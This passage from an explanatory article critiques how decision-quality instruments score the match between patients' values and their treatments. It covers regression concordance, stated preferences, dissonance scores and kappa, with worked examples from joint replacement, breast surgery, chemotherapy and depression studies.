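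The rule for counting matches also produces mismatches when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted probability of surgery of 0.60 and the prediction is exactly right, so 60 had surgery and 40 did not. The method labels all 40 as mismatches. Some of them may have been badly advised, but others may have had good reasons that the survey didn't cover, such as a heart condition or a sick husband to look after. The method also treats a patient with a probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99, though 0.51 is close to a coin flip.

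A patient near the cutoff could also switch from match to mismatch by circling a 7 one month and a 6 the next, even though the retest ICCs were acceptable (0.80 for "avoid surgery" and 0.74 for "not be limited").

Her result even depends on which other patients the researchers recruited. They sought at least 100 patients for each joint and at least 100 each with and without surgery, so the 62% of the sample who had surgery is not the share among everyone who discusses surgery with a doctor. If they had recruited twice as many non-surgical patients of the same kind, the weights on the goals would have stayed about the same, but everyone's predicted odds of surgery would have halved. A patient's predicted probability of 0.60 would have dropped to 0.43, changing her label even though her goals and treatment stayed the same.

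As with knowledge scores, averages over many patients are more trustworthy than individual results. The average predicted probability of surgery was 0.74 among patients who said they preferred surgery, 0.59 among those who were unsure and 0.40 among those who preferred other treatment. The model's predictions therefore at least partly reflect what patients want, and matched patients also reported somewhat more confidence and less regret. If two clinics with similar patients use the same equation and one scores much higher, the difference is worth investigating. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects everyone in the same direction. The method also failed for chemotherapy and for depression medicine.

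The timing of the ratings is also a problem. The men in the prostate study rated their feelings before the researchers knew who would have surgery, but the hip and knee patients typically answered 11 months after deciding. Someone who is happy with her new knee may forget how much she wanted to avoid the operation. If she then rates that wish lower, her treatment looks like a better match for her goals. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might have been different closer to the decision. They could not fit the model to the patients in the Canadian trial, who were still deciding, because too few of them chose to avoid surgery.

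### Asking patients which treatment they wanted

A much simpler method is the stated-preference match. The patient answers the survey question "Which treatment did you want to do to treat your knee osteoarthritis?" by choosing surgery, non-surgical treatment or "I am not sure." Her answer counts as a match if she received the treatment she chose.

Patients who are unsure which treatment they want count as mismatched. In a 2013 memorandum that compared several methods, Sepucha and colleagues argue that helping patients form a preference is part of shared decision making, so the lack of one indicates a gap in care. This makes sense for unsure patients who had surgery, since no one should replace the knee of a patient who isn't sure she wants it. It is less convincing for an unsure patient who has not had surgery, because she may be sensibly putting off a decision that she can make next year.

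The main objection to the stated-preference match is that it sets a low bar, because it takes the patient's conclusion as given. A woman whose surgeon mentions only lumpectomy will probably say that she wanted one, and her treatment will count as a match. Methods that use ratings try to check her conclusion against her reasons. Her ratings might show that she mainly wanted to avoid radiation, which would have pointed towards mastectomy.

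The memorandum also lists weaknesses in those methods. The short list of goals may leave out what mattered most to a particular patient. The regression method needs a choice between two options, so researchers have to group exercise, painkillers and injections together as "non-surgical". Doctors and patients also find its result hard to understand. The memorandum concludes that the stated-preference match is the best method for measuring performance until researchers agree on how to standardise the others. At the time, Sepucha's group was piloting a rule under which patients could not get through the pre-admission tests unless they had stated a clear preference for the operation. The regression method could not be used for such a rule because it doesn't give a reliable answer about one person.

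### Setting the weights in advance

Researchers can also decide beforehand which goals count against each option. The memorandum describes one such measure, a dissonance score, which averages each patient's ratings of the goals that count against the treatment she received. If she had surgery, these goals might be "avoid surgery" and "avoid a long recovery". A high average means the treatment went against things she cared about.

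An important advantage of this method over regression is that a patient's score depends only on her own ratings and the known features of the treatments, not on what happened to other patients. However, somebody has to choose the weights. The dissonance score weights every goal equally, even though a patient may mind surgery far more than a long recovery. The score is also a number on a scale, so classifying treatments as matched or mismatched requires a cutoff or a comparison.

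### Comparing attitude with behaviour

The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice comes from research on screening, and Michie, Dormandy and Marteau published a validation study of it in 2002. It follows a definition quoted by Sprosen and colleagues, in which an informed choice is based on relevant knowledge, consistent with the person's values, and acted on. Researchers test a woman's knowledge, measure her overall attitude to having the screening test, and record whether she has it. A woman with good knowledge has made an informed choice if she has a favourable attitude and takes the test, or an unfavourable attitude and declines it.

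The measure treats a person's values as their overall attitude to one course of action, rather than as a list of separate goals. This works well for screening, where the choice is whether to be screened. Unlike the concordance score, the measure also combines knowledge and values into a single result for each person.

Some later versions of the Multidimensional Measure left out its central comparison, between a patient's values and her choice. Sepucha and colleagues reviewed 86 decision aid trials, 13 of which reported on the agreement between values and choices. Six of those 13 used the Multidimensional Measure. Its form varied, but these trials generally counted a patient as making an informed choice if she passed a knowledge threshold, scored 25 or less on a scale of how unclear she felt about her values, and could say which treatment she intended to have. A patient can meet all these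 conditions and still intend to have a treatment that conflicts with her goals, because none of them depends on whether her choice matches her goals.

This weakens a prominent finding in favour of decision aids. A pooled analysis of eight trials found that aids with exercises to clarify values increased the share of informed, values-based choices by about a quarter. Six of the eight trials used some version of this measure. Sepucha and colleagues concede that the result may mostly restate, in a combined measure, the findings that decision aids increase knowledge and reduce decisional conflict.

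The other seven of the 13 trials used various methods, none of which combined knowledge and concordance into one result. Two used the stated-preference match, one compared how worried men were about dying of prostate cancer with whether they had screening, and two used regression to see how far patients' values explained their choices.

### One patient, four methods

The methods can give different results for the same person. Suppose a woman with a worn knee knows the key facts and chose exercise and painkillers over surgery. She rates "relieve pain" 9, "not be limited" 10, "avoid surgery" 8, "avoid taking pain medicine for a long time" 3 and "avoid a long recovery" 9. On an attitude scale, she indicates that a knee replacement would, on balance, be good for her. But when asked which treatment she wanted, she answers "I am not sure."

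| Method | What represents her values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated-preference match | The treatment she says she wanted | Mismatch, because she is unsure |
| Multidimensional Measure, adapted to surgery | Her overall attitude to surgery | Mismatch, because her attitude is favourable and she had no surgery |
| Dissonance score | Her ratings of the goals that count against a treatment, weighted equally | 7.3 for the treatment she had, 8.5 if she had had surgery, so her treatment fits better |
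| Regression | Her ratings of two goals, weighted by how well they predict treatment in the whole group | Match, because her predicted probability of surgery is 0.44 |

The dissonance figures assume that pain, limits on activity and long-term medicine count against non-surgical treatment, and that the operation and the recovery count against surgery. A developer who sorted the goals differently would get different figures. The regression result is also fragile. If the woman had a worn hip and gave the same answers, her predicted probability would be 0.67 and her treatment would be classed as a mismatch.

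A clinician seeing this patient would learn most from her answer "I am not sure", which calls for another conversation. Her ratings would help in that conversation because they show that she badly wants to be active but dreads both the operation and the recovery. A yes-or-no label from any of the four methods would hide this conflict.

### What the reviews of methods found

Researchers have used all these approaches for decades without settling on one. Sepucha and Ozanne's review, *How to define and measure concordance between patients’ preferences and medical treatments* (2009), covered literature from 1967 to 2007. In 2015, Winn and colleagues updated it, and Munro and colleagues reviewed 18 randomised trials of decision aids. Sprosen and colleagues compared the results of the three reviews. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the reviews sometimes counted studies and sometimes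 measures.

| Review | Studies | Matched values to choice directly | Used regression | Used treatment received | Used intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepucha and Ozanne | 49 | 49% | 44% | 80% | 19% |
| Winn and colleagues | 61 | 49% | 33% | 56% | 43% |
| Munro and colleagues | 18 | 6% | 17% | 17% | 72% |

The last two columns are easy to overlook but important. Munro and colleagues reviewed only trials of decision aids, and most of these compared patients' values with the treatment they intended to have. Intentions are easier to collect because researchers don't have to wait for the treatment. But a study of intentions would count the woman who wanted a mastectomy and got a lumpectomy as a success. Another 44% of the studies in that review used the Multidimensional Measure, which explains why so few appear under direct matching or regression.

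Many entries also didn't assess patients' knowledge. In the first review, only 27% assessed both knowledge and concordance, and 4% reported whether patients had made an informed decision overall. In the update, these figures were 49% and 20%.

### What the current guide recommends

The MGH Health Decision Sciences Center's guide for the hip and knee instruments describes both the stated-preference match and the regression method without ranking them. The quality measure endorsed by the National Quality Forum uses the stated preference, so a patient passes if she has adequate knowledge and a clear preference for surgery. Even with this simpler measure, comparing clinics takes many patients. The guide estimates that detecting a difference of 15 percentage points in the pass rate, such as 25% versus 40%, requires a sample of about 150.

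The endorsed measure covers only people who have had a hip or knee replaced. In the 2013 memorandum, Sepucha and colleagues defend this kind of sampling because operations are easy to find in medical records and because they are most concerned about the decisions of people who have the procedure. That priority is reasonable if the main worry is unnecessary surgery, but the measure would miss every mismatch among patients who had not had surgery, who accounted for about 60 of the roughly 100 mismatches in the hip and knee survey. A hospital that turned away half the people who wanted a new knee could still score 100%, as long as everyone it operated on was informed and wanted the operation.

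## When a concordance score reflects usual practice instead of patients' values

The regression method judges a patient's treatment by comparing it with the treatments that other patients with similar ratings received. This works only if those patients generally got the treatment that fit their values. If they got whatever their doctors usually did, a patient who "matches" has only received the usual treatment.

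### The circularity objection

The objection has four steps:

1. The computer chooses the weights that best fit the treatments patients actually had.
2. Those treatments depend partly on patients' goals, but also on their medical condition, their doctors' habits and the care available to them.
3. The model's predictions therefore reflect all of these influences.
4. A patient counts as a match if she had the treatment that the model predicts.

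A high concordance score can therefore mean that care follows custom, whatever patients want.

In their breast surgery paper, Sepucha and colleagues accept the first step, saying that the score reflects "how well the model fits the observed data". They then add that groups with higher scores are better at matching treatments to goals, which doesn't follow. The second step is hard to dispute, since doctors in different places treat similar patients at different rates. The third step follows from the mathematics, because a logistic regression with an intercept always gives an average predicted probability equal to the treatment rate in the data used to fit it. If 95% of patients had surgery, the average prediction is 0.95, even if half of them didn't want it.

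Suppose a clinic sees 200 people with worn knees. Half clearly rate themselves as wanting surgery and half as wanting to avoid it, but the surgeons ignore the ratings and operate on 95 people in each half. Because the ratings make no difference to who has surgery, the model gives them weights of zero and gives everyone a 0.95 predicted probability of surgery. It therefore predicts surgery for all 200 people, and 190 had it, so the concordance score is 95%. But only 100 people got what they wanted, including 95 who had surgery and 5 who avoided it.

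A clinic could score even higher if its surgeons operated only on the people who wanted to avoid surgery. In the model, a high rating for "avoid surgery" would then predict an operation, and the score would approach 100%. Anyone who checked the model's weights would see the problem, but they couldn't detect it from the score alone.

Weights fitted elsewhere can solve part of the problem. If we scored the first clinic with an equation fitted at hospitals that respect their patients' wishes, the equation would predict no surgery for half of the patients, and the clinic's score would fall to 50%. The published hip and knee equation could be used this way, but only to the extent that the patients behind it got treatments that suited them. Otherwise, clinics that use it would be scored against the usual practice of those patients' hospitals.

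### Comparing the scores with a guess

A useful check is to compare the score with how often you would be right if you guessed that every patient had the more common treatment. In the imagined clinic, this guess is right for 95% of patients, so the model adds nothing. The table shows the same comparison for the three field tests that reported a concordance score from regression.

| Decision | Patients in the model | Commoner treatment | Correct if always guessing it | Concordance score | Goals that predicted treatment |
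|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip or knee replacement | 382 | Surgery | 62% | 73% | 2 |
| Breast surgery | 383 | Lumpectomy | 71% | 89% | 3 |
| Chemotherapy, stage I cancer | 232 | No chemotherapy | 64% | 78% | None to a meaningful extent |

The breast surgery model makes about 62% fewer errors than guessing would, the chemotherapy model 38% fewer and the hip and knee model 30% fewer. The chemotherapy model improves on guessing more than the hip and knee model does, even though patients' goals contributed almost nothing to it. A model can therefore beat guessing even if its predictions depend little on what patients want.

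The researchers also scored each model on the same patients they had used to fit it, which inflates the result. With a few hundred patients and a handful of factors, the inflation is probably modest, and testing the model on new patients would remove it. But this would not answer the circularity objection, because if those patients went to the same doctors, a model that had learned the doctors' habits would also predict their treatment well.

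### Breast surgery, the strongest case

The breast surgery model distinguishes very well between women who had a lumpectomy and women who had a mastectomy. Its c-statistic was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the hip and knee model. It correctly predicted the operation for 93% of the lumpectomy group and 82% of the mastectomy group.

Three goals predicted treatment. Each extra point for "remove breast for peace of mind" multiplied the odds of mastectomy by 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 2.22), and each extra point for avoiding radiation multiplied them by 1.23 (1.11 to 1.36). Each extra point for keeping the breast multiplied them by 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88). All three effects are in the direction we would expect if women got the operation that suited them. Cancer stage, the only medical factor in the model, was not a significant predictor. Sepucha and colleagues excluded women who had a lumpectomy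 followed by a mastectomy, because a medical reason, such as cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, had decided their final operation.

This is much better evidence than the score of 89% alone, but two of the three goals come close to restating an option. A woman who says it was important to remove her breast for peace of mind has almost said she wanted a mastectomy. This item is also by far the strongest predictor in the model. Women who had a mastectomy rated it 9.3 on average, and women who had a lumpectomy rated it 3.5. That 5.8-point difference multiplies the odds of mastectomy by 1.88 to the power of 5.8, or about 39. The same calculation for the other two goals gives about 2.3 for keeping the breast and 1.9 for avoiding radiation.

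The items on wanting to keep the breast and wanting to remove it may each overlap with the treatment. Sepucha and colleagues point out that the two items are not redundant, because their ratings correlate at only −0.46, but that correlation doesn't measure overlap with the treatment. The blank answers support the concern. About 11% of women skipped the item on removing the breast, and 94% of those women had had a lumpectomy. They may have taken it as a question about an operation they hadn't had.

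With items of this kind, the regression method is close to asking patients which treatment they wanted. The items would still reveal whether a clinic ignored its patients' wishes, but they can't show whether a woman's choice of operation fits her reasons. The rating for radiation can show this, because a woman may dread radiation without having decided on an operation.

The hip and knee instrument includes the item "avoid surgery", and the depression instrument includes "avoid taking anti-depressant medicine". Both items clearly predicted treatment. The chemotherapy instrument has no item about avoiding chemotherapy itself, only one about avoiding its serious risks. So the breast surgery model may have outperformed the chemotherapy model partly because of how the developers worded the goals, not only because surgeons listened more closely than oncologists.

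### Chemotherapy, a high score without goals

Clara Lee and colleagues, including Sepucha, restricted their chemotherapy analysis to women with stage I breast cancer. Guidelines generally leave the choice to these patients and their doctors, so patients' goals should have mattered most in this group. The model correctly predicted whether 180 of the 232 women had chemotherapy, a concordance score of 77.6%.

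Age and hormone receptor status, which shows whether hormones can help the tumour grow, accounted for almost all of this. Women with receptor-negative tumours had 14.3 times the odds of having chemotherapy (5.5 to 37), and each extra ten years of age multiplied the odds by 0.46. A woman of 70 therefore had about a tenth of the odds of a woman of 40 with the same tumour type and the same ratings. The only statistically significant goal was having a treatment that was convenient to complete, and the researchers considered its odds ratio of 1.03 too close to 1 to matter.

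Receptor status should influence treatment, since hormone therapy works only for receptor-positive tumours and guidelines recommend chemotherapy more strongly for receptor-negative ones. If receptor status predicts treatment, that may reflect good medicine, but it doesn't show that treatment matched a woman's goals, which the concordance score is supposed to measure. When the researchers looked only at women with receptor-positive tumours, for whom goals should most influence treatment, age was still the only predictor.

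The model was also much less accurate for women who had chemotherapy. It predicted chemotherapy for only 43 of the 84 women who had it, about half, but correctly predicted no chemotherapy for 137 of the 148 who had none.

### Depression, predictions that override what people want

Brodney and colleagues used the stated-preference match as their main measure of concordance and also fitted a regression model to see whether goals predicted who took antidepressants. The average predicted probability of taking them was 0.79 for people who wanted medicine, 0.71 for those who were unsure and 0.56 for those who did not want it. All three averages are above the 0.5 cutoff that earlier instruments used.

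The cutoff would therefore give perverse results for many people. Someone who did not want medicine and had a predicted probability of 0.56 would count as a match only if he took it. If the predictions for people who did not want medicine followed a bell curve, about six in ten of them would be above the cutoff. Fewer than half of the people who did not want medicine actually took it.

The published odds ratios show how this happens. Of the four goals in the model, only avoiding antidepressants clearly predicted treatment, with each extra point multiplying the odds of taking medicine by 0.73. The other three had odds ratios of 1.10 for feeling better quickly, 1.05 for avoiding side effects and 1.03 for relief from symptoms. The paper gives the intercept as 3.08, with an interval of 0.83 to 12.15. The interval is lopsided, which makes sense if 3.08 is the starting odds rather than their logarithm.

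Take a person who rates feeling better quickly 9, avoiding side effects 8, relief from symptoms 9 and avoiding antidepressants 8:

odds = 3.08 × 1.10⁹ × 1.05⁸ × 1.03⁹ × 0.73⁸ ≈ 1.13

probability = 1.13 ÷ (1 + 1.13) ≈ 0.53

The model predicts that this person takes antidepressants, even though he rates avoiding them 8, above the average of 6.8 among people who did not take any. If his answers for the other goals stayed the same, he would have to rate avoiding antidepressants 9 for the prediction to change. His wish to avoid side effects even slightly raises his predicted probability of taking antidepressants, though that odds ratio could easily be due to chance.

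The model starts from high odds of taking medicine because about 70% of the sample took it. The paper's table for the model lists 59 people who did not take medicine, but its table of preferences lists 112. The larger number is probably right, because the average prediction across the three preference groups is 0.70, which equals the share taking medicine if 112 people did not. If only 59 did not, the average would have to be about 0.81.

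Brodney and colleagues also report that the model passed a goodness-of-fit test, and they conclude that preferences accurately predict who takes medicine. But this test only checks whether, for example, about 70% of the people with predictions near 0.70 took it. A model can pass and still be poor at separating people who want medicine from people who don't.

### Correcting for chance

The stated-preference match does not use weights fitted to treatments, so a high treatment rate can't distort it in the same way. But some people will get the treatment they want by chance, particularly when most people both want a treatment and have it. The depression study reports the numbers needed to correct for this.

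| | Wanted medicine | Did not want medicine | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took medicine | 162 | 51 | 45 |
| Did not take medicine | 22 | 62 | 28 |

Brodney and colleagues counted everyone who was unsure as a mismatch, so 224 of 370 people matched, or 60.5%. Leaving out the unsure raises the rate to 75% (224 of 297). Because one scoring rule can change the result this much, comparisons between studies need care. *Prevalence and Correlates of Preference-Concordant Care Among Hospitalized People Receiving Maintenance Dialysis* reports that over 40% of patients said their treatment plan did not fit their preferences, compared with 22% in another study of seriously ill patients, and notes that such percentages vary with the method of measurement.

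To find how much agreement to expect by chance, suppose that wanting medicine and taking it were unrelated. Of the 297 people with a clear preference, 62% wanted medicine and 72% took it, so by chance 0.62 × 0.72, or about 44%, would want it and take it. Another 0.38 × 0.28, or about 11%, would neither want it nor take it. The expected agreement is therefore 55%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved:

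kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.45

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means it is perfect. A kappa of 0.45 means that what people wanted was clearly related to what they took, but many did not get what they wanted. In the imagined clinic, kappa would be 0, because 50% of patients got what they wanted and chance alone would produce 50%.

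Kappa takes the overall treatment rate as given and measures whether the right people got the treatment, so it can't show whether 72% was too many when only 62% wanted medicine. It also doesn't fix the regression method. The chemotherapy model's predictions agree with actual treatment with a kappa of 0.47, but the model uses age and receptor status, not anything women said they wanted.

Brodney and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem. They write that the majority of people who said they did not want medicine took it, but 51 of 113 is 45%, not the 52% they print. That is still a lot of people, although some may have tried medicine during the year and then decided they did not want it.

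### Goals that nearly everyone rates 10

The survey questions also limit what a model can detect. In the chemotherapy study, about 80% of women gave the top rating of 10 to living as long as possible, and 88% gave it to lowering the chance that the cancer would return. In the breast surgery study, 88% gave a 10 to preventing cancer from coming back in the breast. Like the pain relief ratings in the hip and knee survey, these ratings do little to distinguish one patient from another.

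The lack of a clear link in the chemotherapy model is therefore weak evidence that goals didn't matter. The odds ratio for having chemotherapy was 1.78 for each point higher that women rated the goal of lowering the chance of recurrence, but the confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 4.17, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The average rating was 9.93 among women who had chemotherapy and 9.77 among those who did not, a difference too small for a doctor to base a recommendation on.

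The underlying problem is that patients can rate values as important without giving anything up. A woman can rate both long life and avoiding serious side effects 10, but her decision depends on how much risk she would accept for a given improvement in her chances. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of adults in family practices, compared ratings of values with preferences for treatment at the end of life. The correlations were close to zero, between 0.03 and 0.13 in absolute value. Even when the researchers combined the five treatment options into three, the highest was 0.29. The survey asked which treatments people preferred, not which they received, so clinicians ignoring patients' wishes can't fully explain weak links like these.

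### Goals that change after the choice

The women in the breast surgery and chemotherapy studies rated their goals about two and a half years after diagnosis. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the women may have favoured goals consistent with the treatment they had. As in the hip and knee survey, this would make the treatment look like a better match for their goals than it was.

As an extreme case, suppose a hospital chose between mastectomy and lumpectomy by tossing a coin, and every woman later felt she had wanted the operation she got. Women who had mastectomies would say that removing the breast had mattered to them, and women who had lumpectomies would say that keeping it had. The model would predict treatment from these answers almost perfectly, even though the women's values hadn't affected the choice. Asking them which operation they had preferred wouldn't expose the problem, because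 their memory of their preference would have changed too.

Nobody has shown that memories changed this much in the field tests, but some change is plausible. Sepucha and colleagues' review of decision aid trials mentions a theory that people keep reinterpreting a decision after making it. *Making a decision about trial participation* raises a similar concern that people may look back more favourably on joining a clinical trial if they received the treatment they had hoped for. The paper suggests measuring how people deliberate separately from the decision they reach, so that later events can't influence the measurement.

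The best evidence against a large memory effect comes from Collins and colleagues' survey of newly diagnosed women, who could not have adjusted their ratings to fit an operation they had not yet had. According to Sepucha and colleagues, the same three goals predicted treatment in that study. However, two of the three goals still come close to restating an option.

Earlier measurement helps less if patients have no settled goals to report. *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care*, a study of group discussions, quotes Payne, Bettman and colleagues' view that asking for preferences is best seen "as architecture (building a set of values) rather than as archaeology". Some of its participants at first rejected any role for costs in health care, but after discussion most accepted that costs should count for something. If a patient forms her goals while talking with her surgeon, his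 enthusiasm may shape both her ratings and her treatment. Her ratings would then match her treatment even though the surgeon had really made the decision.

But preferences don't always change so easily. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* was a randomised trial in which researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate and made others answer intuitively. Preferences about life-sustaining treatment did not differ between the groups in four scenarios. The trial tested deliberation, though, so it doesn't rule out that a surgeon's recommendation could change preferences. The safest time to ask about goals is probably when Collins and colleagues did, after patients have seen balanced information and before they hear a recommendation.

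### How the developers answer the objection

Sepucha's group has two main replies. One is that the models' predictions differ between patients who said they preferred different treatments, which should not happen if the models reflected only usual practice. The table shows the average predicted probability of each treatment.

| Treatment predicted | Preferred it | Unsure | Preferred not to have it |
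|---|---|---|---|
| Hip or knee replacement | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Mastectomy | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Chemotherapy | 0.52 | 0.28 (both groups combined) | 0.28 (both groups combined) |
| Antidepressants | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

This rules out the imagined clinic, where the model would give everyone the same probability. The separation is impressive for breast surgery. But the chemotherapy results show that a model can separate patients by preference without using their goals. Younger women and women with receptor-negative tumours were more likely to have chemotherapy. If they were also more likely to say they preferred it, perhaps because their doctors had recommended it, a model based on age and receptor status would still separate patients by preference. Such separation is therefore necessary for a good model but not sufficient.

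A weak link between goals and treatment may also reflect a problem with the care rather than a fault in the instrument. Lee and colleagues suggest that doctors may have chosen chemotherapy on medical grounds with little regard for what women wanted. Only 43% of the women in the survey recalled a doctor asking whether they wanted it. But 46% said they had mainly made the final decision themselves, and another 30% said they had shared it equally, so doctors can't simply have imposed their choices. The researchers also accept that their questions may have missed the goals that drove the decisions.

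For depression, Brodney and colleagues consider similar explanations: a health system that pays little attention to preferences, a bias towards medicine, or poor questions. They can't tell which is right, and they had no data on which treatments were available to patients. Simple inattention seems less likely because 73% of those who did not want medicine recalled someone asking about their preference, though asking may not have made much difference to their treatment.

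The suggestion that doctors ignored goals is reasonable, but it creates a serious problem for the concordance score. If doctors did ignore what women wanted from chemotherapy, a measure of whether treatment matched goals should have been low, but it was 77.6%. In that case, a reader might be able to detect poor care from the model's weights but not from the score.

Researchers could reduce this problem by fitting two models of treatment choice, one with only medical and personal factors such as age, and one that also includes patients' goals. The difference in accuracy would show how much goals help predict treatment. For chemotherapy, it would probably be close to zero. The field tests had the data for this comparison but did not report it. Even if the improvement were large, researchers would need to check that patients tended to get the treatments that matched their goals, because a clinic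 that consistently did the opposite would also show a large improvement.

### Taking the weights from patients

A more thorough solution is to stop using treatments to set the weights. *Outcomes associated with matching patients' treatment preferences to physicians' recommendations* describes a measure based on conjoint analysis, in which patients compare treatments with different combinations of features. Their answers show how much of one benefit they would give up for another. Researchers can then compare each patient's preferences with the doctor's recommendation. A hospital's habits don't directly affect these weights, though they may still influence what patients have heard about the options.

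*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* includes a simpler method for a hypothetical choice between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy. For patients who ranked the features of the treatments, the researchers inferred which treatment each patient should prefer from the top-ranked feature. If a high chance of survival came first, they used the second feature instead. This is a practical way to avoid the ceiling problem, because ranking survival first does little to show which treatment suits a patient if almost everyone does it. But a single feature is a crude summary of what someone wants, and the researchers devised the rule after they had collected the data.

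These methods can also be circular. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of exercises that help patients work out what matters to them. The exercises reduced choices that conflicted with patients' values by about 4 percentage points. Multicriteria decision analysis, which calculates how well each option fits a patient's ratings, led to more choices that matched patients' values than the other methods did. That may be a real benefit, but if a trial shows patients which option fits their ratings and then uses similar ratings to grade their choices, some of the improvement may only show that patients followed the calculation.

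## Whether high scores go with better results, and whether they can be raised

A concordance score may reflect doctors' habits more than patients' goals, so researchers need an independent check on it. Outcomes can provide some evidence if researchers compare many patients, even though the developers define decision quality apart from how the treatment turns out. A good decision can still turn out badly for one patient, but if a DQI picks out patients who knew the facts and got the treatment that suited them, those patients should on average be happier with the result than other patients.

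This only works if the patients would consider the outcome good. For example, a woman who avoided knee surgery because she dreaded it would score worse on a pain scale, even though she got what she wanted. Sepucha's group has therefore relied mainly on two questions that let patients apply their own standards: how confident they are that the decision was right for them, and whether they would make the same decision again. The group uses the second question to measure regret.

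### The case for and against regret

The regret question is about the choice, not the patient's health. A woman whose new knee became infected can still say she would have the operation again, because she knew the risk and thought it worth taking.

However, many patients will not fully separate the two. The woman with the infection answers with knowledge she didn't have when she chose, and she may say no even though her decision was sound. In a large group, such bad luck should roughly even out if matched and unmatched patients are equally exposed to it.

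Two other problems do not average out. People tend to come to accept what happened to them, which hides mismatches. And a woman whose surgeon never mentioned mastectomy may report no regret because she has no rejected option to regret, even though she is the kind of patient a DQI should identify. Finding less regret among matched patients is therefore modest evidence for the instrument, and not finding it is only weak evidence against it.

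### What the field tests found

The table compares patients whose treatment matched their preferences with patients whose treatment did not. Researchers judged the match by regression in the first three studies and by patients' stated preferences in the depression study.

| Decision | Study | Confidence, 0 to 10 (matched and unmatched) | Regret (matched and unmatched) | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
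| Hip or knee replacement | Sepucha and colleagues, 2011 | 8.7 and 8.0 | 68% and 52% would definitely decide the same again | Yes, on both |
| Breast surgery | Sepucha and colleagues, 2012 | 9.12 and 9.07 | 91% and 85% would have the same surgery | No |
| Chemotherapy | Lee and colleagues, 2014 | 8.4 and 8.2 | 11.7% and 15.4% had regret | No |
| Depression medicine | Brodney and colleagues, 2021 | – | 1.72 and 2.32 on a scale from 1 (least) to 4 (most) | Yes |

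All the differences are in the expected direction, but only two of the four studies found one that chance would not easily explain.

For breast surgery, Sepucha and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect. Nearly all the women were very confident and had little regret, so matched women could hardly do better. The sample was also small. With a concordance score of 89%, only about 40 women were unmatched, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 points more regret among matched women to about 17 points less. That range includes the 16-point difference in the hip and knee study. The chemotherapy comparison is just as weak, because it depends on 52 unmatched women, of whom 8 had regret. Even with a larger sample, it would be hard to interpret, because the model behind it made almost no use of the women's goals.

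The hip and knee result is clearer, but it is confounded because matched and unmatched patients differed in other ways that could affect regret. Based on the published percentages, about 69% of matched patients had surgery, compared with about 41% of unmatched patients. Joint replacement usually works well, while many of the patients without surgery were presumably still in pain. Suppose that 75% of surgical patients and 45% of the others would definitely decide the same again, whether or not their treatment matched. The share who would do so would then be about 8 points higher among matched patients, half of the observed difference, even though matching had no effect. Sepucha and colleagues used simple tests that do not adjust for treatment. They could have compared matched with unmatched patients separately among those who had surgery and those who did not.

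The depression study found the largest difference, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but its two measures are nearly the same question. Brodney and colleagues asked people in one survey whether they had wanted antidepressants and whether they would make the same decision again. Someone who took the medicine and felt worse may well answer no to both. Answers about what people had wanted were also not very stable, with an ICC of 0.66 when the same people answered again four weeks later, below the target of 0.70.

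In the depression study, half of the unmatched group (73 of 146) were unsure whether they wanted medicine. These people may well also have been less certain that they would do the same again. A fairer test would leave them out and compare people who got what they wanted with people who got the opposite.

### Informed, patient-centered decisions

The comparisons so far don't account for knowledge. The developers combine both parts of the definition in a pass-or-fail result called an informed, patient-centered decision. A patient passes if her knowledge score is above a threshold and her treatment matched what she wanted, usually judged by her stated preference. Everyone else fails, including a patient who knew every fact but was unsure what she wanted.

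HDSC reports that joint replacement patients who passed had less regret and more confidence, and that patients who were more involved in the decision were more likely to pass. It gives no figures for the size of these differences. In a 2013 article, Sepucha and colleagues studied the factors linked to the quality of hip and knee decisions. In 2018 they reported a prospective cohort study, which followed orthopedic patients over time without assigning them to different care. Informed, patient-centered decisions were associated with better health outcomes.

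*Assessing the quality of shared decision making for elective orthopedic surgery* describes a larger survey at four affiliated hospitals. The researchers selected 875 adults who had had surgery to replace a hip or knee or to treat a herniated disc or spinal stenosis, and 646 returned usable answers. Of the joint replacement patients, 70% had made an informed, patient-centered decision, compared with 41% of the spine patients. In at least part of the sample, patients who had made such a decision also improved more in general health.

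This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that better decisions cause better health. A surgeon who takes time to explain an operation may also be better at choosing patients for it or at performing it. The survey gives some reason to suspect this, since results varied widely between surgeons, while the hospital made no clear difference. The researchers adjusted for similarities among patients of the same surgeon, but that kind of adjustment mainly corrects the margin of error and doesn't necessarily remove the effect of a surgeon who is good at both talking and operating. Patients who score well on a knowledge test may also have more education, money and help at home.

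The direction of cause is also uncertain, because all the patients in the survey answered after their operations. Someone who recovered well may remember having wanted the surgery, and her treatment then counts as matching her preference. A prospective study can avoid this by asking about knowledge and preference before anyone knows the outcome, but it can't remove the differences between surgeons or between patients.

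In their DECIDE-OA trial, Sepucha and colleagues randomly assigned patients with hip or knee osteoarthritis to different decision aids. They reported in 2022 that shared decision making was associated with better outcomes for knee patients but not for hip patients. Because the trial did not randomise how well each patient and surgeon shared the decision, this association is open to the same doubts as one from a cohort study.

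The difference between hips and knees might still be real. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, put dissatisfaction at about 7% after total hip replacement and 12% after total knee replacement. If nearly everyone is pleased with a new hip, a better decision can improve the result only slightly. But this explanation came after the finding, and a chance result in one joint could produce the same difference.

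### Measuring the conversation

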